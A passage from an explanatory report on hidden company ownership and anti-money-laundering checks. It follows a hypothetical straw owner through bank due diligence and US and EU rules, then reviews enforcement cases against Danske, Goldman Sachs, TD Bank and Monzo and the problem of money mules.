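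Rules for listed companies show that a low threshold is workable for investors with the staff to comply. Under the *Vote Holder and Issuer Notification Rules* (2024) of the FCA, the British financial regulator, investors in a UK-listed company must report when they reach 3% of the votes and again at each further percentage point. These rules cover large investors with compliance departments, so they are weak evidence about the cost to a small business such as a tile importer. Argentina and Ecuador could supply better evidence, but there seems to be no published count of the controllers whom the stricter rule exposed there.

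A lower threshold would not change the result for Quayside, because Lund holds all of its shares and Brandt holds none. Lowering the threshold would not help with a discretionary trust either, because no beneficiary has a fixed share.

A more direct response is to make nominees disclose whom they act for. In 2023, British shareholders who held shares for someone else did not have to tell Companies House who that person was. The company was supposed to find out and name that person instead. Lord Vaux proposed requiring shareholders to state whether they held shares for someone else and, if so, for whom. The government opposed this but supported a narrower rule for foreign companies that hold British land as nominees. Advani and colleagues estimated that the narrower rule would cover about 3,000 of the 18,000 properties that foreign trustees held.

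The main drawback of publishing trust information is the loss of privacy. Ministers defended keeping it secret, arguing that most trusts are family arrangements and many exist for children or vulnerable people. The researchers answered that the register already lets people at serious risk of violence or intimidation keep their details private, and that it gives no general exemption to children who own shares without a trust. Fewer than 30 people appeared to have used the protection for those at risk. The comparison with children who own shares directly is a good one, although beneficiaries who face no violence may still have reasons to keep their family's money private.

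How much disclosure would reveal depends on who the nominees are. A licensed firm that supplies directors to hundreds of clients would probably comply, since a false statement could put it out of business. Most of the nominees in FATF and the Egmont Group's cases seem to have been less formal. To keep Brandt hidden, Lund would have to tick a box declaring that he holds the shares for himself, which he has already told the register and the bank. The declaration would still add a risk for him, because it would be his own false statement and prosecutors could charge him with it. That might give him a reason to name Brandt if the police questioned him.

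## What a bank checks when a company opens an account

Suppose Peter Lund forms Quayside Imports in Delaware and takes its papers to an American bank. The bank may be the first institution to ask who owns the company, because most companies formed in the United States no longer report their owners to the federal register. Lund tells the bank the truth about everything except Anna Brandt's role in the company.

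### From the application form to the risk profile

The bank first confirms that Quayside exists by comparing its name, address and tax number with its formation papers or a state database. It also has to decide whether the beneficial ownership rule applies, because the Code of Federal Regulations excludes listed companies, government bodies and most regulated financial firms. A charity has to name only a controlling person. Some accounts are also exempt, such as store credit of up to $50,000 for buying that store's goods. Quayside qualifies for none of these exemptions, so the bank gives Lund the form.

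Lund lists himself as the owner of 100% of the shares and as the one person who controls the company. FinCEN expects the person in the second role to be a high-level official who is responsible for how the company is run and can get information about its daily business. As sole director, Lund fits this description on paper.

The person who opens the account doesn't have to be an owner. Quayside could send its bookkeeper, who would certify the answers to the best of her knowledge. If she wrongly believes that Lund owns the company, she will sign a false form in good faith.

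If other companies held Quayside's shares, Lund would have to work out indirect stakes. The rule has no formula for them, but FinCEN's guidance gives an example. In it, Betty holds 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. FinCEN adds the two stakes, so the customer has to name her. Carl and Diane, who each hold 16⅔% through the second company, do not have to be named. The figures are consistent with multiplying stakes along the chain, so Brandt's 24% through Alster, the holding company she controlled in the previous section's example, would not make her an owner for the bank either.

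Next, the bank verifies the identity of everyone on the form. It needs each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, which it can confirm by looking at a passport or driving licence, phoning the person, comparing the details with another source, asking another bank for a reference, or obtaining a financial statement. All of these would confirm that Lund is who he says he is. If the financial statement incidentally showed that he had $4,000 in savings, a clerk could also wonder how he paid for the first shipment of tiles.

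Finally, before opening the account, the bank works out what sort of customer Quayside is. American banks must understand the nature and purpose of the relationship and use that to build a risk profile. Lund might say that Quayside buys tiles in Portugal, sells them to builders' merchants and expects to take in about $50,000 a month. If the customer looks risky, FinCEN accepts that a bank may reasonably decide that the names of owners below 25% would not help, and monitor the customer more closely instead.

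### Verifying the person and verifying the claim

The bank has to verify Lund's identity but not his claim to own Quayside. It "may rely on the information supplied by the legal entity customer" about its beneficial owners, provided the bank has "no knowledge of facts that would reasonably call into question the reliability" of that information. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*, FinCEN repeated the distinction when it proposed changes to the rule in November 2026.

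Whether the bank can rely on Lund's form depends largely on what else it happens to know. If he tells the clerk that he has to ask Anna before choosing an account, the clerk has a reason to doubt the form, though people could disagree about whether one remark is enough. A clerk who never chats with customers would not hear this, and the bank may then rely on what he wrote. A bank that asks fewer questions will find fewer facts that oblige it to doubt the answers, and only its own risk procedures encourage it to ask more.

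There is a decent argument for leaving the rule like this. A bank can't search Brandt's house or compel Lund to talk, and most small companies fill in the form honestly. Even a false form has some use, since the bank must keep it for five years after the account closes. Investigators who come to suspect Quayside can see what the company claimed and who signed.

### The February 2026 order and the proposed revision

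FinCEN's order of 13 February 2026 ended the duty to repeat the ownership questions for every new account. A bank that uses the order has to identify and verify the owners on three occasions:

- when the company opens its first account with that bank;
- when the bank learns of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the earlier information;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures call for it.

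Banks can still choose to ask every time. FinCEN judged the change unlikely to undermine the risk-based system, according to a summary by the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government.

FinCEN is probably right about a case like Quayside's, because Lund would give the same false answer on both forms. The repeat check was more useful for finding legitimate changes in ownership, such as a founder who had sold her shares since opening the first account. It may also have caught an occasional liar who gave a different name the second time by mistake.

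The order matters more because of two older gaps. Banks never had to go back and ask who owned the companies whose accounts were opened before 11 May 2018, and a routine periodic review doesn't by itself oblige them to ask. A company that opened its account in 2017 may therefore never have told its bank who owns it, unless ordinary monitoring suggested a change of owner.

In November 2026 FinCEN proposed making the order a permanent part of the rule. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) describes the other proposed changes. Banks would no longer be allowed to identify a beneficial owner by an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the tax authority issues to people who can't get a Social Security number. They could ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work if they saw signs of risk. They could also get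 an owner's details from an outside vendor, but someone from the company would still have to certify them. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and the 2016 rule and the February order continue to apply until FinCEN issues a final rule.

The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, welcomed the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. Very little in the proposal would make it harder for Lund to lie. He names himself, so he can answer the questions about identification numbers and immigration truthfully. A vendor might help if it had independent evidence about who funded Quayside, but not if it copied its data from a register that Lund had filled in.

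### What EU banks will have to do from July 2027

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027. Banks in the EU already have similar duties under national laws based on EU directives, but the regulation will apply to them directly and set more detailed rules.

| | US bank rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership test | 25% or more | 25% or more, with a lower threshold possible for riskier kinds of company |
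| Control test | One person | Everyone who controls the company by other means |
| If no owner turns up | The form still names one controlling person | The bank records that it found no owner and identifies the senior managers |
| Ownership register | No duty to consult it | The bank reports discrepancies with it, normally within 14 days |
| Updating the file | When doubts arise or the bank's risk procedures require it | At least every year for high-risk customers and every five years for others |

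An EU bank must also be satisfied that it knows who the beneficial owner is and understand the company's ownership and control structure. It can't just take the customer's word, but it only has to take reasonable measures to check. If Brandt paid for Quayside but Lund holds the share certificates, a bank could take those measures and still identify the wrong person as the beneficial owner.

Another part of the regulation requires banks to ask, where necessary, about the source of a customer's funds, and this question is more dangerous for Brandt. Lund can easily produce a share register in his own name, but it is harder for him to produce a believable history for $300,000 he never had. He could call it a loan from a friend, but then the bank would ask who the friend is, and Brandt would have to appear in the file as the lender or find somebody else to pose as one. How often clerks will press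 the point is a matter for supervisors, and there can be no evidence on it until the regulation has been in force for a while.

### Testing banks with risky customers

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports a field experiment on an earlier step in the process, testing whether banks treat suspicious companies differently from harmless ones. The researchers formed real shell companies and used them to request corporate accounts by e-mail from the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies looked like a corruption risk, some like a terrorist financing risk and some like a tax evasion risk, while the rest looked harmless.

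An earlier conference paper, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The researchers wrote to 12,000 banks and other financial intermediaries, covering every country, and chose at random which of their twelve companies approached each firm. They made some approaches look risky by varying where the company was incorporated and how the e-mail was worded, using the warning signs in regulators' own manuals. They also varied the company's claimed turnover, from $500,000 to $30 million, to test whether money would tempt banks to take a risk.

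Banks replied to risky and harmless companies, offered them accounts and properly identified their owners at nearly the same rates. Even the strongest warning signs made only a small difference, and a sixtyfold difference in turnover had no significant effect on the outcome. Scholars the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected banks to respond to risk, and under the FATF standard banks are supposed to scrutinize riskier customers more closely.

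The finding that money had no detectable effect is the more surprising one, because it counts against the usual view that banks knowingly take dirty customers for profit. Greed should have led banks to prefer the company with $30 million, and fear should have led them to avoid the one that looked like a terrorist financier. Findley and colleagues think that the staff who answer such e-mails mostly follow organisational scripts, which are standard routines for handling any enquiry. They predicted this before running the experiment, which makes the explanation more credible than one fitted afterwards, although they could not observe the routines directly from outside.

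If they are right, larger fines may do little unless banks change their routine in response. A bank could, for instance, make staff ask every new company who paid in its capital, so a clerk would ask Lund without having to suspect him.

The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about hidden controllers. Like the earlier e-mails to company service providers, it tested only the first contact, and a bank may assess risk later, when it sees the company's papers. It also tested whether banks responded to visible warning signs, and Quayside, a domestic tile importer with a local director, has none. Even a bank that was perfectly sensitive to risk would have welcomed it.

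Other evidence suggests that the later stages can fail too. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by the British regulator of the time, in which over half of the banks failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers. Some of these banks had the information they needed to be careful, but justified skipping the checks by saying that the customer was "very nice" or came "from a respectable family".

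In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a wider reform of American banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the reform would keep ongoing due diligence and have banks direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. That is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget if banks can tell the two groups apart. The experiment is the best available reason to doubt that they can, at least when a customer first makes contact.

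### From alerts to reports

Once Quayside has its account, software does most of the monitoring. It compares each payment with fixed rules and with the pattern the bank expects from the customer. Typical rules flag cash deposits just below the amount that banks must report automatically, or money that arrives and leaves within a day or two. When a payment triggers a rule, the software creates an alert that a member of staff has to review.

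Suppose $400,000 arrives from a company in Hamburg in March and goes out to Portugal two days later. This may set off two alerts, one because the amount is eight times the monthly income Lund predicted and one because the money moved so quickly. An analyst opens the file, sees that the company imports tiles, and asks Lund to explain. If he sends a loan agreement and a supplier's invoice, she will probably close the alerts. If his answer makes no sense, she passes the case to an investigator, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. In the United States, the bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the suspicious facts, and it is not allowed to tell Lund that it has filed.

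The alert gives the bank a second chance to find Brandt, perhaps a better one than the form, because the money did not come from Lund. If the analyst discovers that Brandt owns the Hamburg company and suspects that she also owns Quayside, the bank can no longer rely on the form and has to identify the owners again. But Brandt can avoid most of this by having Lund predict $400,000 a month at the start, because the software would then not flag the payment's size.

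Banks choose how sensitive the rules are. Lower limits catch more suspicious payments but also produce many more alerts about ordinary ones. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so roughly 4% of alerts led to a report. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Together, these figures suggest that about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

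The institute wants lighter duties for its members, and the second figure probably understates how useful the reports are. American investigators can search FinCEN's database of reports without contacting the bank, and a report that nobody reads for three years may become useful when a new suspect appears. Europol, the EU's police agency, used a different measure in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) and found a somewhat higher figure, with about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the EU leading to further investigation.

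Both sets of figures cover every kind of suspicion, from stolen cards to terrorist financing, and do not show how many reports concerned a company whose declared owner was false. They also count only the customers who set off an alert. A bank could halve its false alarms by raising its alert thresholds, which would increase the share of useful alerts but let more people like Brandt go unnoticed.

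## Enforcement cases in which banks missed or ignored the real controller

Banks keep customer files and suspicious activity reports confidential, so outsiders seldom learn what a bank knew about a customer unless the authorities punish the bank. The settlement then often includes a detailed account of what its staff wrote and said. Settlements with Danske Bank, Goldman Sachs and TD Bank, and a British fine for Monzo, show three kinds of failure. A bank may never collect information about who controls a customer, it may collect false information, or its staff may know or suspect the truth and do nothing useful about it. In the case of Quayside Imports, the bank might leave the owner's line on the form blank, accept Peter Lund's name, or ignore a clerk who had met Anna Brandt.

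Danske and Goldman accepted the facts stated in their settlements. TD Bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

In 2007 Danske, Denmark's largest bank, bought the Finnish bank Sampo, which had a large business in Estonia. Much of that business served customers outside Estonia, many of them in Russia. These non-residents brought in more than half of the Estonian branch's profits. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2022, many of them used shell companies to hide their owners. Branch staff opened accounts for companies they knew to be shells, and sometimes formed a shell for a customer in return for a "consulting fee".

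Some of the information never reached the bank. Representatives could open accounts from Russia without sending the papers to Estonia, and some customers were unregulated payment firms that moved money for people whose names the branch didn't have. The files that did exist were often poor. In early 2014, auditors from headquarters took only a few days to find shell companies with false or insufficient information in their files. They also noticed that relationship managers seemed to know more about the customers than the files showed.

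An owner could stay in business at the branch even after a bank had identified him. The branch needed accounts at American banks to make payments in dollars, and those banks relied on Danske for information about its customers. In December 2011 one of them asked about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with parties under US sanctions. The branch sent a form naming the owner. When the American bank asked whether it had any more information on the company or its affiliates, the branch said no, although the same owner had three other accounts there. In February 2012 the American bank told the branch to stop sending it the company's payments. The relationship manager replied that the company no longer had an account. This was true because the company had closed it, but the owner carried on through his other three shells.

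The warnings began almost immediately. In 2007 the Russian central bank wrote to Danske about billions of roubles a month in payments for goods that did not appear to exist. The same year, the Estonian regulator reported that the branch's written policies mostly complied with the law but that the branch followed them only "formally". In 2008 one of the American banks learned that after it questioned customers' payments, the branch advised those customers to split their business among several companies. Danske's managers said the American bank had misunderstood.

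The most useful warning came in December 2013 from a senior employee in Estonia, who found that British companies were moving millions of dollars through the branch while reporting no income or assets to Companies House. British companies did not yet have to name their beneficial owners, but their ordinary accounts were enough to show that something was wrong.

Danske's own auditors confirmed the problems within weeks, and an outside firm found 17 shortcomings. Executives then blocked an independent investigation and chose to wind the business down gradually. The branch moved about $160 billion through American banks for these customers between 2007 and 2016. About $40 billion of that moved after the whistleblower had written to the bank, between 2014 and the closure of the portfolio in January 2016.

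The case became public in 2017 through press reports. Danske commissioned an investigation by the law firm Bruun & Hjejle and published the results in September 2018. GIJN's *Document of the Day* (2018), from a network of investigative journalists, reports that the investigation covered about 15,000 customers and $235 billion in questionable transactions. The Justice Department's smaller figure of $160 billion covers all the non-resident customers' payments, but only those through American banks. Neither total measures laundered money, though Danske itself linked "billions" to money laundering and other crimes. The bank agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*.

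### Goldman Sachs and the Malaysian fund

In 2012 and 2013 Goldman arranged three bond issues that raised about $6.5 billion for 1MDB, a development company wholly and openly owned by the Malaysian government. The deals involved Low Taek Jho, known as Jho Low, a Malaysian intermediary with contacts in the governments of Malaysia and Abu Dhabi. Some of Goldman's bankers hid his role from their colleagues. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Low told the bankers Tim Leissner and Roger Ng in February 2012 that officials in both countries would have to be bribed to approve the first deal.

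Goldman's compliance staff had already rejected Low twice. In 2009 Ng proposed him as a private banking client, and they turned him down after getting no satisfactory answer about where his wealth came from. In early 2011 Leissner tried to bring in two of Low's companies, and then Low himself, through the Singapore office without mentioning the earlier refusal. Compliance rejected all three, and one senior employee called Low "a name to be avoided".

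When the bond deals came up, Goldman's control staff suspected that Low was involved. Colleagues asked the deal team about him, or about an unnamed intermediary, at least five times between March 2012 and April 2013. They accepted the denial each time, although Leissner admitted during the first deal that Low had arranged a meeting for him with an Abu Dhabi official. Goldman had searched bankers' e-mails on other deals. A search here would have found messages linking Low to the bonds and shown that Leissner and Ng were using personal addresses for the firm's business.

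The deals themselves also contained warning signs. Within weeks of raising $1.75 billion, and before spending it all, 1MDB asked to borrow another $1.75 billion to buy a company that cost about $814 million. A few months later it asked for $3 billion more without saying what the money was for. Goldman never verified what had happened to the earlier proceeds.

On 22 May 2012 Goldman Sachs sent about $907.5 million to a subsidiary of 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. That day about $577 million went on to a British Virgin Islands shell company with a name similar to that of Aabar, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm that had a part in the deal. The shell company's account had two signatories, both senior Aabar officials. But Aabar had no connection with the company, and the financier Jho Low controlled the account. A clerk at the shell company's bank could have confirmed that both signatories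 worked for the real Aabar and still missed Low.

Goldman Sachs arranged bonds for 1MDB, Malaysia's state investment fund. In May 2013 a Goldman banker told a senior executive on a recorded line that an Abu Dhabi official involved in the deals wanted money for himself. The executive asked why that was disturbing and suggested it was nothing new. By 2015 press reports were linking the financier Jho Low to the bonds, but Goldman did not voluntarily disclose the matter. In 2020 it agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Goldman Sachs Charged in Foreign Bribery Case*.

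The bribery scheme ran from 2009 to 2014, involved about $1.6 billion in bribes, and earned Goldman more than $600 million. Prosecutors said at least $2.7 billion was misappropriated, according to *Goldman Sachs 1MDB Settlement Exposes Rift Between Business and Compliance*, from ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the American subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, agreed in October 2024 to pay $3.1 billion to the Justice Department and three regulators, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which covers 2012 to May 2024, describes several groups of customers, including one whose leader regularly came to the bank counter himself.

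Da Ying Sze ran a network that laundered an estimated $650 million in cash, including drug money, between 2016 and 2021. More than $400 million in transactions went through TD Bank accounts held by shell companies and Sze's associates. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 and identify the person who makes them. Branch staff knew who Sze was, but they repeatedly put the account holders' names and identity documents on the reports instead. Once they accepted a photo of an absent customer's licence that he showed them on his phone. FinCEN counted more than 500 inaccurate cash reports connected with Sze, and these reports sent investigators after the wrong people.

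Sze gave employees of financial institutions at least $57,000 in gift cards in 2020 and 2021. Other TD staff reported suspicious activity. In May 2020 a branch reported two members of the network for working together to deposit cash at different branches. A manager in the investigations unit replied that the branch could stop sending such reports for six months because the unit was already looking into the matter, and some employees took this to mean that the activity was acceptable. In 2020 a compliance analyst also flagged a clothing company connected with Sze, which handled $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter. The senior compliance officer who received the report asked only that it come less often. Even after the police told the bank that Sze was behind the transactions, TD took almost two years to correct any of the suspicious activity reports.

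In a second case, a TD branch employee opened more than 2,000 accounts and, from early 2021, took bribes to help launder money. Many of the accounts were for shell companies with nominee owners, and together the accounts moved over $200 million. The employee often ignored the rule that customers had to come to the branch. Five of the companies, formed in the United States and controlled by Colombians, received about $12 million in transfers, and another $12 million was withdrawn from cash machines in Colombia. On average, TD took five months to report those accounts and eight months to close them.

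Other customers gave TD information that their account activity contradicted. One group told the bank that it expected annual sales of no more than $1 million, then moved over $1 billion through its accounts in about nine months. TD didn't know who had originally sent much of the money.

FinCEN calculated that TD had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions accurately and on time. Police work uncovered much of the conduct. In one group of cases involving New York companies that claimed to deal in precious metals, TD filed its first suspicious activity report more than a year after the activity began, and only after several subpoenas. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's note *TD Bank To Pay Historic $3 Billion Over AML Compliance Violations* (2024) reports that investigations of the bank's clients had led to the arrest of two employees and implicated three more.

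### Monzo

In July 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority fined Monzo, a British app-based bank, £21.1 million for weak checks on new customers, poor risk assessment and inadequate monitoring between 2018 and 2020. Monzo had accepted well-known London landmarks as some customers' addresses. In August 2020 the regulator barred it from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but it took on more than 34,000 of them by June 2022.

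The British case did not depend on any particular hidden controller or amount of laundered money, so it is weak evidence about concealed ownership. It is more useful for showing what a fast-growing bank may never check. A bank that accepts an implausible address from an account holder is unlikely to notice that someone else is directing that person.

### Sorting the failures

Each bank failed in all three ways, although the balance differed:

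| Case | Never collected | Collected but false | Known or suspected, then ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danske, 2007–2016, $160 billion through US banks | The people whose money the payment firms moved | Files on shell companies | Owners known to staff; warnings from 2007 onwards |
| Goldman, 2009–2014, $6.5 billion in bonds | How 1MDB used the earlier proceeds | The deal team's denials about Low | Low's earlier rejections and his part in arranging a meeting |
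| TD, 2012–2024, $1.5 billion not properly reported | Identity details for many large cash transactions | Nominee owners; cash reports naming absent customers | Sze at the counter; requests to close accounts |
| Monzo, 2018–2022, no published total | Reliable checks on new customers | Landmarks given as addresses | The ban on high-risk customers |

Whether a bank received false information or ignored what it knew depends on whose knowledge counts as the bank's. Goldman's compliance staff received false denials about Low, but Leissner, who also worked for Goldman, knew the truth. At TD, the people who wrote the false cash reports could see Sze in front of them. In all three of the larger cases, at least one employee knew about the hidden person, and in most of them that employee gained from keeping quiet.

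A better ownership register would have helped less with the first two kinds of case than one might expect. It could fill a gap in a bank's file if the customer's owner had reported truthfully. It would not have named the people whose money passed through Danske's payment firms, because they were the firms' clients, not their owners. For TD's shell companies, it would probably have listed the same nominees.

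A register might have helped more in the case of the owner with four shell companies. The American bank already had his name but no way to look up his other companies. A register searchable by owner might have shown them if he had filed under his own name and the companies came from countries whose registers the bank could search. The bank would have had to do the search itself, because the relationship manager who answered its questions was misleading it.

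No register would have changed what happened after staff had raised the alarm. That matters most for Danske, which had the whistleblower's warning before the last $40 billion moved. It also applies to TD, whose customers received about $5 billion between 2018 and 2021 after compliance staff had asked to close their accounts. The banks already had the evidence that would have helped in Leissner's e-mails, the payment records of Danske's branch and TD's security footage of Sze. Someone independent of the employees who dealt with the customer had to look at it.

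Profit also seems to play a larger part in these cases than in the e-mail experiment by Findley and colleagues, where it made no significant difference. That experiment tested how banks treated strangers, while the enforcement cases concern customers whose value managers already knew. A TD sales team noted that the cash made the precious metals companies "so lucrative". One Danske executive recalled the chief executive advising caution about closing the non-resident business because there was "a lot of money" in it. Profit may matter much more when a bank decides whether to keep a customer than when it decides whether to accept one. But prosecutors look for evidence of motive, so their documents will contain plenty of it.

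### What enforcement records leave out

Authorities can act against a bank only if it was at fault. Even in a civil case, FinCEN must show at least reckless disregard or wilful blindness to penalise a wilful violation. If a bank checked Lund's passport, took his form, monitored the account and never had a reason to doubt him, it followed the rules, and the authorities would have no case against it even though Brandt stayed hidden. Enforcement records therefore overrepresent cases in which banks ignored information, compared with those in which the controller deceived everyone. The table's last column does not show that most banks know who their hidden customers are.

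Successful refusals are also missing because they rarely become public. Goldman's rejection of Low as a client is known only because Goldman later failed to keep him out of the bond deals. Similarly, another bank's decision to close the accounts of TD's precious metals customers is known only from a footnote to an order about TD. That bank, which is unnamed, closed the accounts after less than a month, around the time the customers began using TD. TD kept them for about a year.

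Refusal does not always stop the customer, either. In 2013 an American bank that Danske used decided to end its relationship with Danske's Estonian branch, but let the branch close the account voluntarily because it wanted to keep Danske's other business. Danske then told another American bank that it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers. The new bank opened an account in October 2013 and processed about $3.8 billion for the non-resident customers. It did not know about the first bank's concerns, which its relationship manager later said would have been important to know. The Estonian regulator found that the branch did something similar with its own customers, asking suspicious clients to leave instead of ending the relationship itself and filing the required report.

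Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases because they leave out the controllers whom banks turned away and those whom no bank noticed. The published cases are also large, since authorities are more likely to spend years on a bank that moved billions than on one that missed the controller of a single company.

### The defence of the system

Regulators and banks mostly blame the way these banks applied the rules. Danske Bank accepts that many of its Estonian customers "should never have been customers with us" and attributes this partly to the branch's insufficient attention to money laundering rules. The outside auditors who examined the branch considered its gaps worse than those they had seen at other banks in the region. FinCEN found that TD spent an order of magnitude less than its peers on compliance, and that with an adequate programme the bank could probably have prevented,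 limited or at least promptly reported many of the crimes.

Early warnings at the two banks give this view some support. Goldman's compliance department reached the right conclusion about Low years before the press did, and TD's branch staff reported Sze's associates. FinCEN also mentions cases in which TD detected misconduct by its own employees and told the police. The checks raised suspicions often enough, but managers then failed to act on them.

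But other institutions did not always do better. Sze also laundered money through banks other than TD, and the American bank that took over Danske's dollar payments accepted false answers on its questionnaires. Supervisors could be too trusting as well. Denmark's financial regulator, the Danish FSA, says it asked Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor about the Estonian business. Both replied that there were no problems, in the same year that the Estonian regulator found deficiencies and issued an order. The Danish FSA passed the bank's assurance on to the Estonians.

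Few figures exist to test the defence, though TD's account closures give an idea of scale. Customers waiting for TD to close their accounts received more than $5 billion in 2018–2021, averaging more than $250,000 per account, which implies roughly 20,000 accounts. FinCEN does not say how many of them had a hidden owner. It also cautions that closing an account isn't always the right response and that closer monitoring or restrictions may be enough. No one seems to have published a count of the companies that banks refused because they couldn't establish who controlled them. Banks could publish such totals without naming any customer or revealing whether they had filed a report.

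## Money mules, straw owners and rented identities

Peter Lund passes an identity check because the passport and the face are both his. He would also pass if Anna Brandt had threatened him or told him that opening the account was part of a new job. Banks designed the check to catch people who pretend to be someone else, but Lund is lying about who runs Quayside Imports, which a passport doesn't show.

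### Four kinds of false name

A money mule is a real person whose bank account is used to move someone else's money. *Following the Fraud*, a paper from the British think tank RUSI, describes accounts that the mule operates but the fraudster controls. Some mules know what they are doing and take a commission. Others have been deceived by a fake job advertisement or an online romance, according to Business Standard's *Maharashtra, UP among 10 high risk states leading in mule account cases*.

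A straw owner, such as Lund, is a real person falsely presented as the owner of a company or asset. Straw owners are often relatives or associates of the controller, unlike professional nominees, who may lawfully serve hundreds of clients. If Quayside only passed on Brandt's money, Lund would be much like a money mule, except that the money would move through a company's account instead of his own.

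The other two kinds are used without anyone's consent. A criminal can steal a real person's details, and the victim may not find out until a debt collector writes. Or the criminal can invent a person, sometimes by mixing real details with made-up ones, which investigators call a synthetic identity. A rented identity falls between theft and muling, because the owner of the name is paid to lend it or to show their face on a video call.

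| Name on the file | Does the person exist? | What happens at the identity check | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money mule | Yes | Passes with a genuine document | Payments that don't fit the customer |
| Straw owner | Yes | Passes with a genuine document | Evidence of who paid and who gives the orders |
| Stolen identity | Yes, usually unaware | An impostor has to get past the face comparison | A face that doesn't match, or a complaint from the victim |
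| Invented identity | No | A forgery has to get through | An official population record, such as Denmark's |

Criminals can switch between these methods. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes a group that, according to investigators, first opened bank accounts with the personal data of Spanish citizens. It later recruited Ukrainian women who had temporary protection in Spain. The group sent them to Spain, accompanied them while they opened accounts, and returned them to Ukraine soon afterwards. Police identified 55 victims and traced or blocked 153 accounts in 11 countries. Because the women were real refugees with genuine papers, a bank clerk would have had no good reason to turn them away.

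### How many mules there are

Totals for money mules differ greatly because police, banks and regulators count different things. In 2023, police from 26 countries working with Europol identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and arrested 1,013 people, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

*Firms' use of the National Fraud Database* (2025), a review by the FCA, the British financial regulator, found that 25 firms dropped 194,084 money mules between January 2022 and September 2023. The firms reported only 37% of these mules to the database, which members use to warn each other about customers. One firm reported 6%, while some reported more than 66%.

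Firms fail to report some mules to the database out of carelessness. The regulator reviewed a sample of unreported cases and disagreed with the firm's decision in nearly a third of them. But a report also requires evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, criminal, and firms find that hard to prove. The rule protects people whom criminals have tricked, but it also means that a mule who was deceived, or can plausibly claim to have been, is likely to be missing from the database when he applies to the next bank.

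Cifas, the non-profit organisation that runs the database, has since introduced a separate category for mules. Members recorded over 22,000 cases under it in 2025, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports that members recorded more than 13,000 cases linked to muling in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. People under 30 made up 57% of these cases. It isn't clear how much of the increase is new crime, because the category is recent and Cifas attributes rising fraud figures partly to better reporting.

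Members recorded nearly 130,000 identity frauds in the same six months, about ten times the number of mule cases. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because victims of identity theft have good reason to report it and willing mules don't. The FCA's much larger count of mules shows that many were never recorded in the database.

India's figures are larger still. The government shares a registry of suspects with banks. The registry includes "layer 1" accounts, which receive money directly from fraud victims. In March 2026 a minister said the government had shared over 2.7 million mule accounts, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026). By the end of June the total was 3.2 million, and participating institutions had declined transactions worth about ₹257 billion, the Free Press Journal reported. These totals count accounts, and one person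 can hold several.

In 2025 India's federal police, the Central Bureau of Investigation, counted about 850,000 mule accounts at some 700 bank branches. The average of about 1,200 per branch suggests problems at the branches as well as with the customers. The Week's *Over 8.5 lakh mule accounts in 700 bank branches* (2025) describes the accounts as opened with fake IDs, whereas officials quoted by Business Standard describe the holders as unsuspecting people and willing accomplices. Better document checks would help against fake IDs but not with unsuspecting holders or accomplices.

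Police in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh are investigating 4,086 first-layer accounts in a November 2026 operation. They will examine whether the documents behind the accounts were genuine and who persuaded the holders to hand the accounts over, according to the Free Press Journal's *MP Cyber Police Launch 'Operation Matrix-2'*. A published breakdown of forged and genuine documents would be more useful than another national total.

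### Checks by camera

Many banks let people open accounts from home. The applicant photographs an identity document and then takes a picture or video of himself. Software checks the document for signs of tampering and compares the two faces. Some systems also require him to turn his head to show that a live person is in front of the camera.

Identity-checking software can wrongly accept an impostor or a forgery, or wrongly reject an honest applicant. A laboratory can measure how often each happens by submitting documents and faces whose status it already knows. These error rates don't include mules, because a mule's passport is genuine and the face matches it, which is what the software was built to check.

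Outside the laboratory, even the first kind of mistake is hard to count, because a forgery that gets through looks to the bank like a genuine new customer. The Cifas totals don't solve this, since they include only the identity frauds that somebody recognised and omit the number of applications that members checked.

Cifas warns that generative AI tools let criminals produce convincing impersonations, fake documents and synthetic identities "at speed and scale", but its announcements don't give the number of cases involving them.

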